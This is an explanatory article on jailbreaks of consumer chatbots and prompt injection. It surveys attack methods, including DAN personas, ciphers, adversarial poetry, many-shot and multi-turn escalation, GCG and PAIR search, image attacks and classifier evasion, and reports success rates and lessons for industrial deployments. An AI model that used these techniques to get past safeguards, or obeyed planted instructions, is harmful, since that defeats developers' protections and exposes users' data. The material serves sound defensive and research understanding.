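# Jailbreaks of consumer chatbots and what they teach about securing industrial AI deployments

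## What is a jailbreak, and how does it differ from a prompt injection?

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a chatbot to produce something its safeguards should block. The word came into use for chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when users found they could often get round its restrictions by describing an imaginary scene where they did not apply. Prompt injection is a related attack on software that companies build around the same models, using text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the people it works for.

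Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who attacks whom, though they have a common technical cause and many people use the terms interchangeably. A user jailbreaks a chatbot to get an answer that the developer wanted to withhold. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim, and the attacker may never have opened the program.

### One stream of text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on vast amounts of text from the internet, after which it can continue almost any text, including harmful text. They then train it further on sample answers that people have written and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This later stage includes safety training, which makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, such as for help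 with a weapon. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, not a rule that a programmer wrote into the software. Many developers also add a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them.

The developer of a product built on the model gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. If the product looks things up, the documents it finds are added to the input too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. Its input holds an instruction to be helpful and concise, a question about a company's net income, the earlier answer, a follow-up question and two retrieved documents, all in one context. Data and instructions share one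 channel, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of such applications to this.

Developers wrap each part of the text a model reads in role tags, special markers that label it as system prompt, user message, the model's own output or material from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that these tags also rank the parts by authority. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat a web page fetched by a tool as information, never as instructions. A language model has only learned these ranks from examples, whereas an operating system enforces similar ranks in code, so that a program without permission to delete a file cannot delete it however the request is worded.

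The model has learned only imperfectly to use tags to tell roles apart. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. They trained them on identical web text inside different tags, so that only the tags could make a difference. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words, so the style of a passage affected the role the model assigned more than the tags did. One gardening chat is a small sample, but the researchers found the same pattern in other models when they put text that sounded like a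 user's inside the tags for tool output.

On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns that text into action. The software prompts the model, reads from the output which tool to use and with what inputs, runs the tool, and puts the result into the next prompt. The tool may send an email, run code or change a record. This loop matters for security because each round can bring in new text from outside, and because the software may carry out a sentence as a command when a person in a chat window would have read and judged it first.

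### The three attacks, with harmless examples

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot not to swear. A user who wants it to swear asks for a scene in a play about a foul-mouthed sailor, and the chatbot includes swearing in the sailor's lines. This is a jailbreak because the user sought output that the safeguards should have prevented, and no third party's text was involved.

In a direct prompt injection, the user overrides instructions that an application has given the model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, describes a translation service that pastes whatever the user types after an instruction to translate it into French. A user who types a request to forget that instruction and tell a poem like a pirate has a good chance of getting the poem. The model has then followed the user's instruction instead of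 the developer's, but this is not a jailbreak because no safeguard forbids pirate poems.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or file that a model will read while working for someone else. For example, a restaurant could add a line to its website, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that summarises the page to end with a limerick. A customer who asks an assistant for the opening hours would then get a limerick as well, despite having typed an ordinary question and seen nothing unusual on the page. If the assistant can send email, a different hidden line might make it leak the customer's private correspondence.

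An attacker can combine the two techniques, for instance by planting a jailbreak in a document so that the model carries out an instruction it would normally refuse. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* acknowledges such combinations but still treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as distinct.

### Where the terms came from

According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, shortly before it got its current name, and called it "command injection". That September, Riley Goodside published experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3. He instructed the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to ignore that instruction and output a taunt. The model output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not be diverted by them.

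Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after the first of these examples. He took it from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a website builds its database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type, a visitor can delete a whole table by typing part of a command where a name should go. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately. Willison hoped for a similar interface to language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but by April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the models' current architecture.

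Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, used the name indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user writes the prompt. At the time, most people who worried about prompt injection assumed that the user would type it. The researchers tested the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The researchers also listed emails, code in public repositories, and text that users copy from an attacker's website and paste into a chatbot as possible routes. They compared letting a model process untrusted text with running a stranger's program on a computer.

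### The dispute over definitions

Some definitions treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, which is influential among companies. According to Real Python's summary, the list's 2025 entry on prompt injection describes jailbreaking as the form in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third time running in the August 2026 edition, though relatively few incidents had been recorded.

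Willison has objected for years to treating the two terms as one, and Willison (2024) is a post devoted to the distinction. He says prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. Jailbreaking covers attacks that "attempt to subvert safety filters built into the LLMs themselves", in his wording as copied by maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*.

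Willison's reason for insisting on the distinction is practical. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that developers who think prompt injection is another word for jailbreaking tend to ignore it, because a chatbot that gives out a recipe for napalm embarrasses the company that trained it, not them. They therefore overlook an attack on their own application and their users' data. He accepts some of the blame for the confusion, since people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that his term meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot.

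NIST's usage lies between these positions. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by where the attacker stands:

- A direct prompting attack comes from the primary user of the system. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output.
- A prompt injection exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. It is direct when the user supplies the input, and indirect when the attacker controls a resource, such as a web page, that the model takes in.

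Under this scheme, a user can attempt either a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection, and one message can be both. An earlier edition of the taxonomy put jailbreaking under prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short January 2024 note on that edition. The 2025 glossary no longer does this, but the body of the taxonomy still lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect prompt injection, although the attacker there is by definition not the user. Ye and colleagues define an injection differently, as low-ranking text disguised as higher-ranking text, and only some jailbreaks work that way.

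Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts how an exchange on X that included Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed its author's mind about the distinction. OWASP's grouping has some basis, since both attacks work through the same stream of text and often use similar wording. Willison's division is more useful to a company deciding what to defend, because a model that refuses every dangerous question may still follow an instruction in an email to forward a customer list. A single figure for "prompt injection" that mixes the two attacks would hide this difference.

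People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak because they disagree about what a model's safeguards should block. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to accounts collected by Willison (2026), researchers had given the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but fixed it when asked, and with further manual work the researchers turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic called this potentially a narrow jailbreak rather than a universal one, meaning a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read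 the government's report, thought it was not a jailbreak, because defenders need such a model to repair faulty code.

### The parties and the industrial settings

Four parties recur in these attacks, and each influences the model in a different way. The model developer trains the model, which shapes what it will refuse. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product or process, writes the system prompt and decides which documents and tools to connect. The user types the requests. The outsider has no account or permissions, but can get text to the model by sending an email or publishing a web page.

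An industrial deployment is the use of a model inside an organisation's own processes, and the roles of the four parties differ across its main settings. A company's public chatbot is closest to a consumer product, because anyone can be the user. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Strangers quickly embarrassed the startup by getting the bot to repeat nonsense, disclose its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

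The users of an internal assistant or agent are employees whom the company knows by name, but the model reads text from customers, suppliers and the open web. Microsoft 365 Copilot, one such assistant, is on Willison's long list of products in which researchers found ways to extract private data by prompt injection.

The third setting is a model connected to operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, power lines and production lines. The model may only be able to read measurements and give advice, or it may be able to change settings. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which attackers needed only an emailed invitation to turn on a boiler.

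An example of the second setting is a fictional company that makes industrial pumps. It has bought access to a large developer's model and set it up as a maintenance assistant for its factory. The IT department wrote the system prompt. Technicians ask the assistant why a machine is vibrating or when a seal is due for replacement, and it searches the manuals and suppliers' emails for an answer. It also drafts work orders, which are a technician's instructions on which machine to open, what to replace and when. It isn't connected to the controllers on the factory floor. Suppliers have no accounts on the assistant, but when one emails a revised service interval, that email goes into the same stream of text as the IT department's instructions.

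## What kinds of jailbreak have worked against public chatbots, and why?

Jailbreaks work mainly because safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a chatbot's training, and often conflicts with it. Since late 2022, users and researchers have bypassed chatbots' safeguards with invented characters, coded messages, poems, gradually escalating conversations and automated trial and error. Developers have blocked many of the individual prompts, but most of the ideas behind them still work in revised form.

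### Two failures of safety training

Most later explanations start from two failures that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in *Jailbroken* (2023). They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a user can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. In the play about a foul-mouthed sailor, a mild case, following the instruction and writing a convincing scene both favour swearing, and only the safety training favours declining.

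The second failure is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a vast range of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of requests. It may therefore understand and answer a request in an unusual form because nothing in its safety training resembled that form. The researchers' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

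Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red-teaming. Red-teaming means attacking your own system, or paying others to attack it, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none.

To test competing objectives, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement, and it answered 22% of the requests. When told to begin with a plain greeting, it answered 6%. There were only 32 requests, so the difference is seven answers versus two, which is weak evidence. A second comparison was clearer. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests when given rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed.

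Putting both the request and the reply in Base64 succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%. It apparently could not read Base64, since 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor relevant answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not prevent jailbreaks by themselves, because safety training has to cover each new ability.

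Combining techniques worked far better than using them singly. The best combination succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4, and a different one succeeded on 84% of requests to Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The best attacks did about as well on 317 other requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks.

Neither company had published the details of its training, so the evidence for both causes was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood, and tried to explain them by examining which domains of language each stage of training had covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation. Its experiments combined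 techniques that a model could resist individually, to make requests less like anything in the model's safety training.

### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins. They studied small models with downloadable weights, chiefly Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they gave it 330 harmful requests, 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model from before safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. Forcing its replies to begin with a refusal cut that rate to 2% with the most effective wording. Changing the first few words of a model's replies is therefore enough to make it look safe in ordinary tests.

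A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Training that reduces the chance of starting a harmful answer to zero prevents such answers in normal use, even if the chance of finishing one, once started, stays at 100%. The model would then still complete a harmful answer that somebody else had started.

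Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the start of the model's reply themselves. After five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and after 40 tokens in 57%. An ordinary chat window does not let users write part of the model's reply, but Anthropic's interface for developers did at the time. Other attacks exploit the same weakness indirectly by making the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

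The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write sample answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. By the time the model learns from judgements of its own replies, it already opens with a refusal so reliably that it almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that force the reply to start with 40 harmful tokens fell from 57% to 4.5%. An attack that appends a computed string to the request fell from 66% to 19%, and one that samples replies under many settings fell from 84% to 1%. The model lost little of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. Because one change weakened all three attacks, shallow training probably helped each of them succeed, at least in this small model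 from 2023.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in a model's internal activity become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, and are easiest to detect if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The model therefore has the information it would need to stop, but does not reliably act on it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that suppresses harmful text throughout the reply, about three times as strongly in total as a standard method. The standard method protected the later part of an answer only weakly, with average suppression of 3.3 between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 9.0 for staged training.

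Shallow safety also affects companies that fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88% with six steps of training on 100 harmful examples. Training on harmless conversation summaries also raised it, to 23%. Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the input, so it isn't a jailbreak, but a company such as the pump maker could accidentally weaken its assistant's refusals by fine-tuning the model on old work orders.

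### How surveys sort the attacks

Researchers have published well over a hundred jailbreak methods, and surveys group them in different ways. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), sort attacks into seven classes by their main mechanism, such as optimisation, human persuasion strategies or multi-turn conversations. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *SoK* for short, sort 116 attacks first by whether they need access to the model's internals, then divide those that don't by the part of an agent they target, such as its planning, memory or tools.

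ArtPrompt, a 2024 attack that draws a sensitive word as a picture made of keyboard characters, falls into a different category in each scheme. Xu and colleagues group it with attacks on specific flaws in a model. Mia and colleagues group it with attacks that enter through the user's message. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by technique, with text and images treated separately, and classes ArtPrompt as steganography, the hiding of one message inside another.

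The schemes differ because people who train models need to know what caused a failure, while companies that run agents need to know which component to protect. The surveys also define jailbreaking differently. Mia and colleagues count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, so an injection that only makes the chatbot write a limerick would not qualify.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for eight of these attacks on five of the models.

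| Attack and year | Main idea | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | o1-mini (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | Qwen3-235B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer, 2023 | variants of ready-made prompts | 92.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| ReNeLLM, 2023 | request placed inside another task | 83.0 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 81.0 |
| CipherChat, 2023 | ciphers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
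| Multijail, 2023 | other languages | 68.5 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |
| ActorBreaker, 2024 | conversation of several turns | 70.0 | 53.0 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 64.5 |
| LLM-Adaptive, 2024 | optimisation | 95.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Best-of-N, 2024 | repeated sampling | 42.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| PAIR, 2023 | another model rewrites the request | 67.5 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 54.5 | 80.0 |

Across all 13 attacks, the average was 59% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 17% for o1-mini and 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues describe this as a leap in robustness and suggest that it came from training models to reason about safety rules before answering, more red-teaming and several layers of defence. But Qwen3-235B, one of the newest models in the test, averaged 62%, slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. How much a developer invested in safety seems to have mattered more than the model's release date.

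All of these models are now old. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and ran them on four recent models. In their published form, the methods succeeded 18.8% of the time on average.

### Role-play and persona prompts

In a persona jailbreak, the user describes a character who has no rules and tells the chatbot to answer as that character. The best-known example is DAN, short for "do anything now". Wei and colleagues attribute its success to competing objectives. The prompt's many detailed instructions about how to play the part exploit the model's training to follow instructions, and the label it requires at the start of each answer makes a refusal less likely.

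In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. The first DAN-type prompt in their collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

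The prompts worked well at the time. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them on questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted, and GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the time on average. The most effective prompt reached 99.8%, and five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These figures overstate the effect of the jailbreaks, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. The questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which the models often provided anyway.

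Developers responded quickly. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. The training also made Claude refuse a harmless test question placed inside one of those prompts. The original DAN family had stopped spreading by the end of October 2023. OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November, after which 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The new protection seems to have depended partly on exact wording. When the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

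Simple personas have since become much less effective against the better-defended chatbots, as GPTFuzzer's 1% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests. ReNeLLM, a related but subtler attack, has remained effective for longer. It rewords a request and places it inside an apparently ordinary task, such as completing a piece of code, and it succeeded on 79.5% of requests to the same model. It was also the least consistent of the 13 attacks. When Xu and colleagues repeated it ten times on each of 12 questions, it typically worked on some attempts and failed on others. In 2026, fictional framing still appears in the combined attacks that Ma and colleagues generated.

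### Disguise by code, language or literary form

These attacks change the form of a request but keep its meaning. They work because of mismatched generalisation. The first public examples appeared within months of ChatGPT's release, when users tried Morse code, misspellings and simple ciphers. In 2023, CipherChat developed systematic attacks using ciphers, and Multijail did the same with less common languages.

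Multijail's success rate fell from 68.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 17% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because developers had extended safety training to more languages. CipherChat's rose from 9.5% to 42.5% between the same two models, as Wei and colleagues would have predicted, since the stronger model could read ciphers that the weaker one could not. However, OpenAI's o1-mini answered only 0.5% of the enciphered requests, which suggests that more capable models need not be more vulnerable to ciphers if their safety training keeps up with their abilities.

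Harmful requests written as poems have also worked. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each of which expressed a harmful request through metaphor and ended with an instruction. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to all 20 poems, OpenAI's GPT-5 to two, and the smaller GPT-5 nano to none.

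The 20 poems were a selection, so 62% is not a fair estimate for poetry in general. Bisconti and colleagues also had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark into verse, with a single method and no adjustment for each request. The average success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse:

- For DeepSeek's chat model V3.1 it rose from 9% to 77%.
- For GPT-5 it rose from 1% to 6%.
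- For Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell slightly, from 2.3% to 0.6%.

Three of the 25 AI models tested also judged the replies, although people checked a sample of their verdicts. A reply could count as unsafe if it went along with the request, even if it gave little practical help. Both points make the exact percentages uncertain, but they could hardly explain a fivefold difference between prose and verse. The researchers did not establish whether metaphor, rhythm or something else caused the difference. In some model families, the smaller versions refused more often, perhaps because they did not understand what the poem was asking for.

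Older jailbreaks that disguise a request often fail now in their published form, but revising them can make them work again. Ma and colleagues tested an attack that replaces words with emoji, and it succeeded only 0.5% of the time on the four models they used. An automated revision that kept the basic idea raised the success rate to 60.5%.

### Long contexts filled with examples

A model picks up patterns from its prompt as well as from its training. If the prompt contains several questions answered in a certain style, the model tends to answer the next one in the same style. An attacker can exploit this by including invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should have refused. The model's tendency to continue the pattern then competes with its tendency to refuse. Very long prompts may also cause mismatched generalisation, because most safety training uses short conversations.

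One of the attacks Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 used a few examples. It succeeded on 53% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. As developers raised the amount of text a model could take in at once, attackers could include hundreds of examples. Anthropic described this version in April 2024 and called it many-shot jailbreaking.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues still treat the manipulation of examples as a separate class of attack. Mia and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, among others, on an agent built on small open models. The attack's success rate fell to zero when they added examples of refusals to the prompt, so defenders can also use models' sensitivity to examples. However, results from small models and short prompts are a poor guide to how several hundred examples would affect a large chatbot.

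### Gradual escalation over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the user starts with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps, building on the chatbot's own answers, so that no message looks much worse than the one before. The earliest such attack in Xu and colleagues' survey dates from 2023, but the best known is Crescendo, published in 2024.

Both of the causes Wei and colleagues identify help explain why jailbreaks that unfold over a long conversation work. After a long, cooperative conversation, the model is most likely to keep cooperating when the harmful request arrives. Xu and colleagues add that most safety training consists of short, single exchanges, so long conversations are unfamiliar to the model, just as ciphers are.

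In their tests, multi-turn attacks were among the most widely effective. One of these, ActorBreaker, had an average success rate of 61% over the ten models and still reached 53% on o1-mini, where optimisation attacks failed completely. It is slower than most attacks and used about 82,000 tokens per goal in one test, roughly 90 times as many as the method that used the fewest.

Escalation also still worked on widely used models in 2026. Ma and colleagues ran the original version of Crescendo, by then two years old, on seven recent models. It succeeded on 42% of requests on average, with rates of 20% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (the lowest), 52% on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 68% on DeepSeek V4 Flash (the highest). The attack requires only patience and ordinary language, and a safeguard that judges each message separately is poorly suited to stopping it.

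### Automated search

An attacker can use a computer to search for a jailbreak. GCG, published in 2023, was the first such method to attract wide attention. It adds a string of characters, often meaningless to a reader, to the end of a request. It then repeatedly uses the model's internal calculations to find changes to the string that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Qi and colleagues see this as directly exploiting shallow safety training, because the search needs to influence only the first few words of the reply and the model then continues by itself. In their tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 66% of requests from one standard set.

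The makers of closed chatbots do not reveal these internal calculations, so an attacker has to find a string that works on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Some later methods need only the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. In tests by Xu and colleagues, one of these methods, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded on at least 95% of requests with several models but on none with o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also used more tokens than any other attack they measured, about 444,000 per goal. So by 2025, optimisation had become unreliable against the best-defended models, though it still almost always worked on Qwen3-235B.

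Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's workings. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on another attempt, especially if the attacker varies the wording or layout a little. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model will refuse some requests however often the attacker repeats them. Even so, a low success rate per attempt offers little protection if a user can try all day. In Qi and colleagues' tests, sampling responses under varied settings reached an 84% success rate on one set of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Best-of-N, which makes small random edits to the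 text between attempts, had a success rate of only 4.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but that figure depends heavily on how many attempts they allowed.

The third form of search uses another language model to write the prompts. In PAIR, published in 2023, an attacking model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. The resulting prompts read like normal text, which makes them harder to detect than GCG's strings. PAIR doesn't rely on a single weakness, because the attacking model can try role-play, disguise or anything else that seems promising. In 2025, PAIR still succeeded on 80% of requests to Qwen3-235B, but on only 14% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

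Agents that write code have since made this approach much stronger. Ma and colleagues let one inspect, rewrite and combine their 47 attack programs, keeping a change only if it raised the success rate. Revision improved 44 of the 47 programs and raised the average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. Combining two programs added an average of 10.7 percentage points to the success rate of the better one. The agent's most successful programs also worked on requests and models that weren't used to develop them.

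The researchers then gave coding agents this collection of attacks and allowed them ten queries to the target chatbot for each of 50 harmful requests. The agents succeeded on 100% of the requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. An attack counted as a success only if an AI judge gave the reply the highest of five grades for harmfulness, and the judge agreed well with people on a sample. These are the highest success rates against recent chatbots among the comparisons described here, and they come more from adapting known ideas than from finding a new weakness. Blocking a published attack does not protect a chatbot for long if software can produce a working variant in a few tries.

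### Images and audio

A chatbot that accepts pictures converts them into the same kind of internal numbers it uses for text and processes the two together. Safety training based mainly on text may not work when the same request comes in a picture. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) therefore applies Wei and colleagues' two causes to these models.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, sort these attacks by where the combination of image and text goes wrong. In the simplest case, the image alone carries the harmful content. FigStep, for example, shows the request as writing in an image. A 2024 attack by some of the researchers who studied shallow safety is closer to GCG. It is a universal jailbreak that calculates small changes to an image that lead the model to comply with many different harmful requests.

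Other attacks use images and text together. One from 2024 pairs an innocent question with a picture whose internal representation is close to that of harmful content. An attack can also split a harmful meaning between the image and the text, so that each looks harmless on its own. A filter that checks them separately can miss this.

Li and colleagues note that some of these attacks require access to only part of the system, such as the component that converts images. GCG requires access to the whole model. However, an attack developed on one component may fail on a chatbot that uses another. Li and colleagues treat all of these routes as open problems in 2026. Most of the research concerns still images, and the survey extends its conclusions to audio and video largely by analogy.

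### Attacks on the safety classifier

Many public chatbots now back up the model's own refusals with a safety classifier, so an attacker has to get past both. The basic weakness, which Wei and colleagues foresaw in 2023, is that a classifier less capable than the chatbot cannot flag a message that only the chatbot can decode. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, but between two models rather than between two stages of training one model.

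Some attacks target the classifier directly. PRP, from 2024, gets the chatbot to include a computed string in its answer so that a second model checking the answer misjudges it. Other methods use the classifier's scores to adjust a prompt until it is rated harmless, much as GCG adjusts a string. They work best if the attacker can see those scores or has a copy of the classifier, but the companies behind large chatbots usually reveal neither.

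Attacks designed only to fool the chatbot can get past a classifier too. Xu and colleagues placed Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta publishes, around a small open model from Mistral. It cut the success of LLM-Adaptive, an optimised attack, by 99%, but that of PAIR by only 25% and that of ActorBreaker by 21%. PAIR and ActorBreaker both produce fluent, ordinary-looking text, and ActorBreaker also spreads the harmful request over several messages. Classifiers that developers train for their own chatbots can do considerably better, but they also have to recognise harmful conversations in which every message may look innocent.

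## How often do jailbreaks succeed today, and how serious are they?

In 2025 and 2026, testers with a few hours got forbidden material out of every leading chatbot they attacked. A single hostile message now works only a few per cent of the time against the best-defended models, but a determined attacker usually sends more than one. People agree much less about how much harm a given jailbreak makes possible. In June 2026 a dispute over that question took one of the most capable models off the market for 19 days.

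### How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, an attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once and 299 for a 95% chance. If a developer cuts p tenfold, to 0.1%, the chance over 100 tries drops from 63% to about 10%, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63%. Lowering the rate per try delays the attacker, which helps most if something else, such as an account suspension, stops them before a try succeeds.

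The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but an average success rate can hide large differences between requests. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1% of forbidden requests in a test with one try per request. The first has a 1% chance of answering any forbidden request on every try. The second always answers the same 1% of requests and never answers the rest. Someone who tries one randomly chosen request 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once with the first chatbot, but only a 1% chance with the second. Real chatbots lie somewhere in between, and testers must repeat the same requests to find out where.

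Somebody, or more often another model, must also judge whether each reply counts as a success. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures. The published rate will then be

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Judging errors proportionally distort measured success rates most for the best-defended chatbots. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of successful jailbreaks but counts 2% of failed ones as successes. If the true success rate is 60%, the measured rate will be about 55%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will be 2.9%, and about two thirds of the jailbreaks counted as successes will actually have failed.

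Judges also apply different standards, and Ma and colleagues used a much stricter one than Bisconti and colleagues. Attackers vary just as much in skill, from people who paste in a prompt they found online to specialists who work on one model for hours. Two published success rates are seldom comparable, because the requests, the judge, the number of tries and the kind of attacker would all have to be similar.

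### Requests that the chatbot never refused

A harmful answer isn't evidence of a jailbreak if the chatbot would have given it without one. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran in November and December 2025. The testers posed as users planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. On average, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses and Perplexity in all of them, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%.

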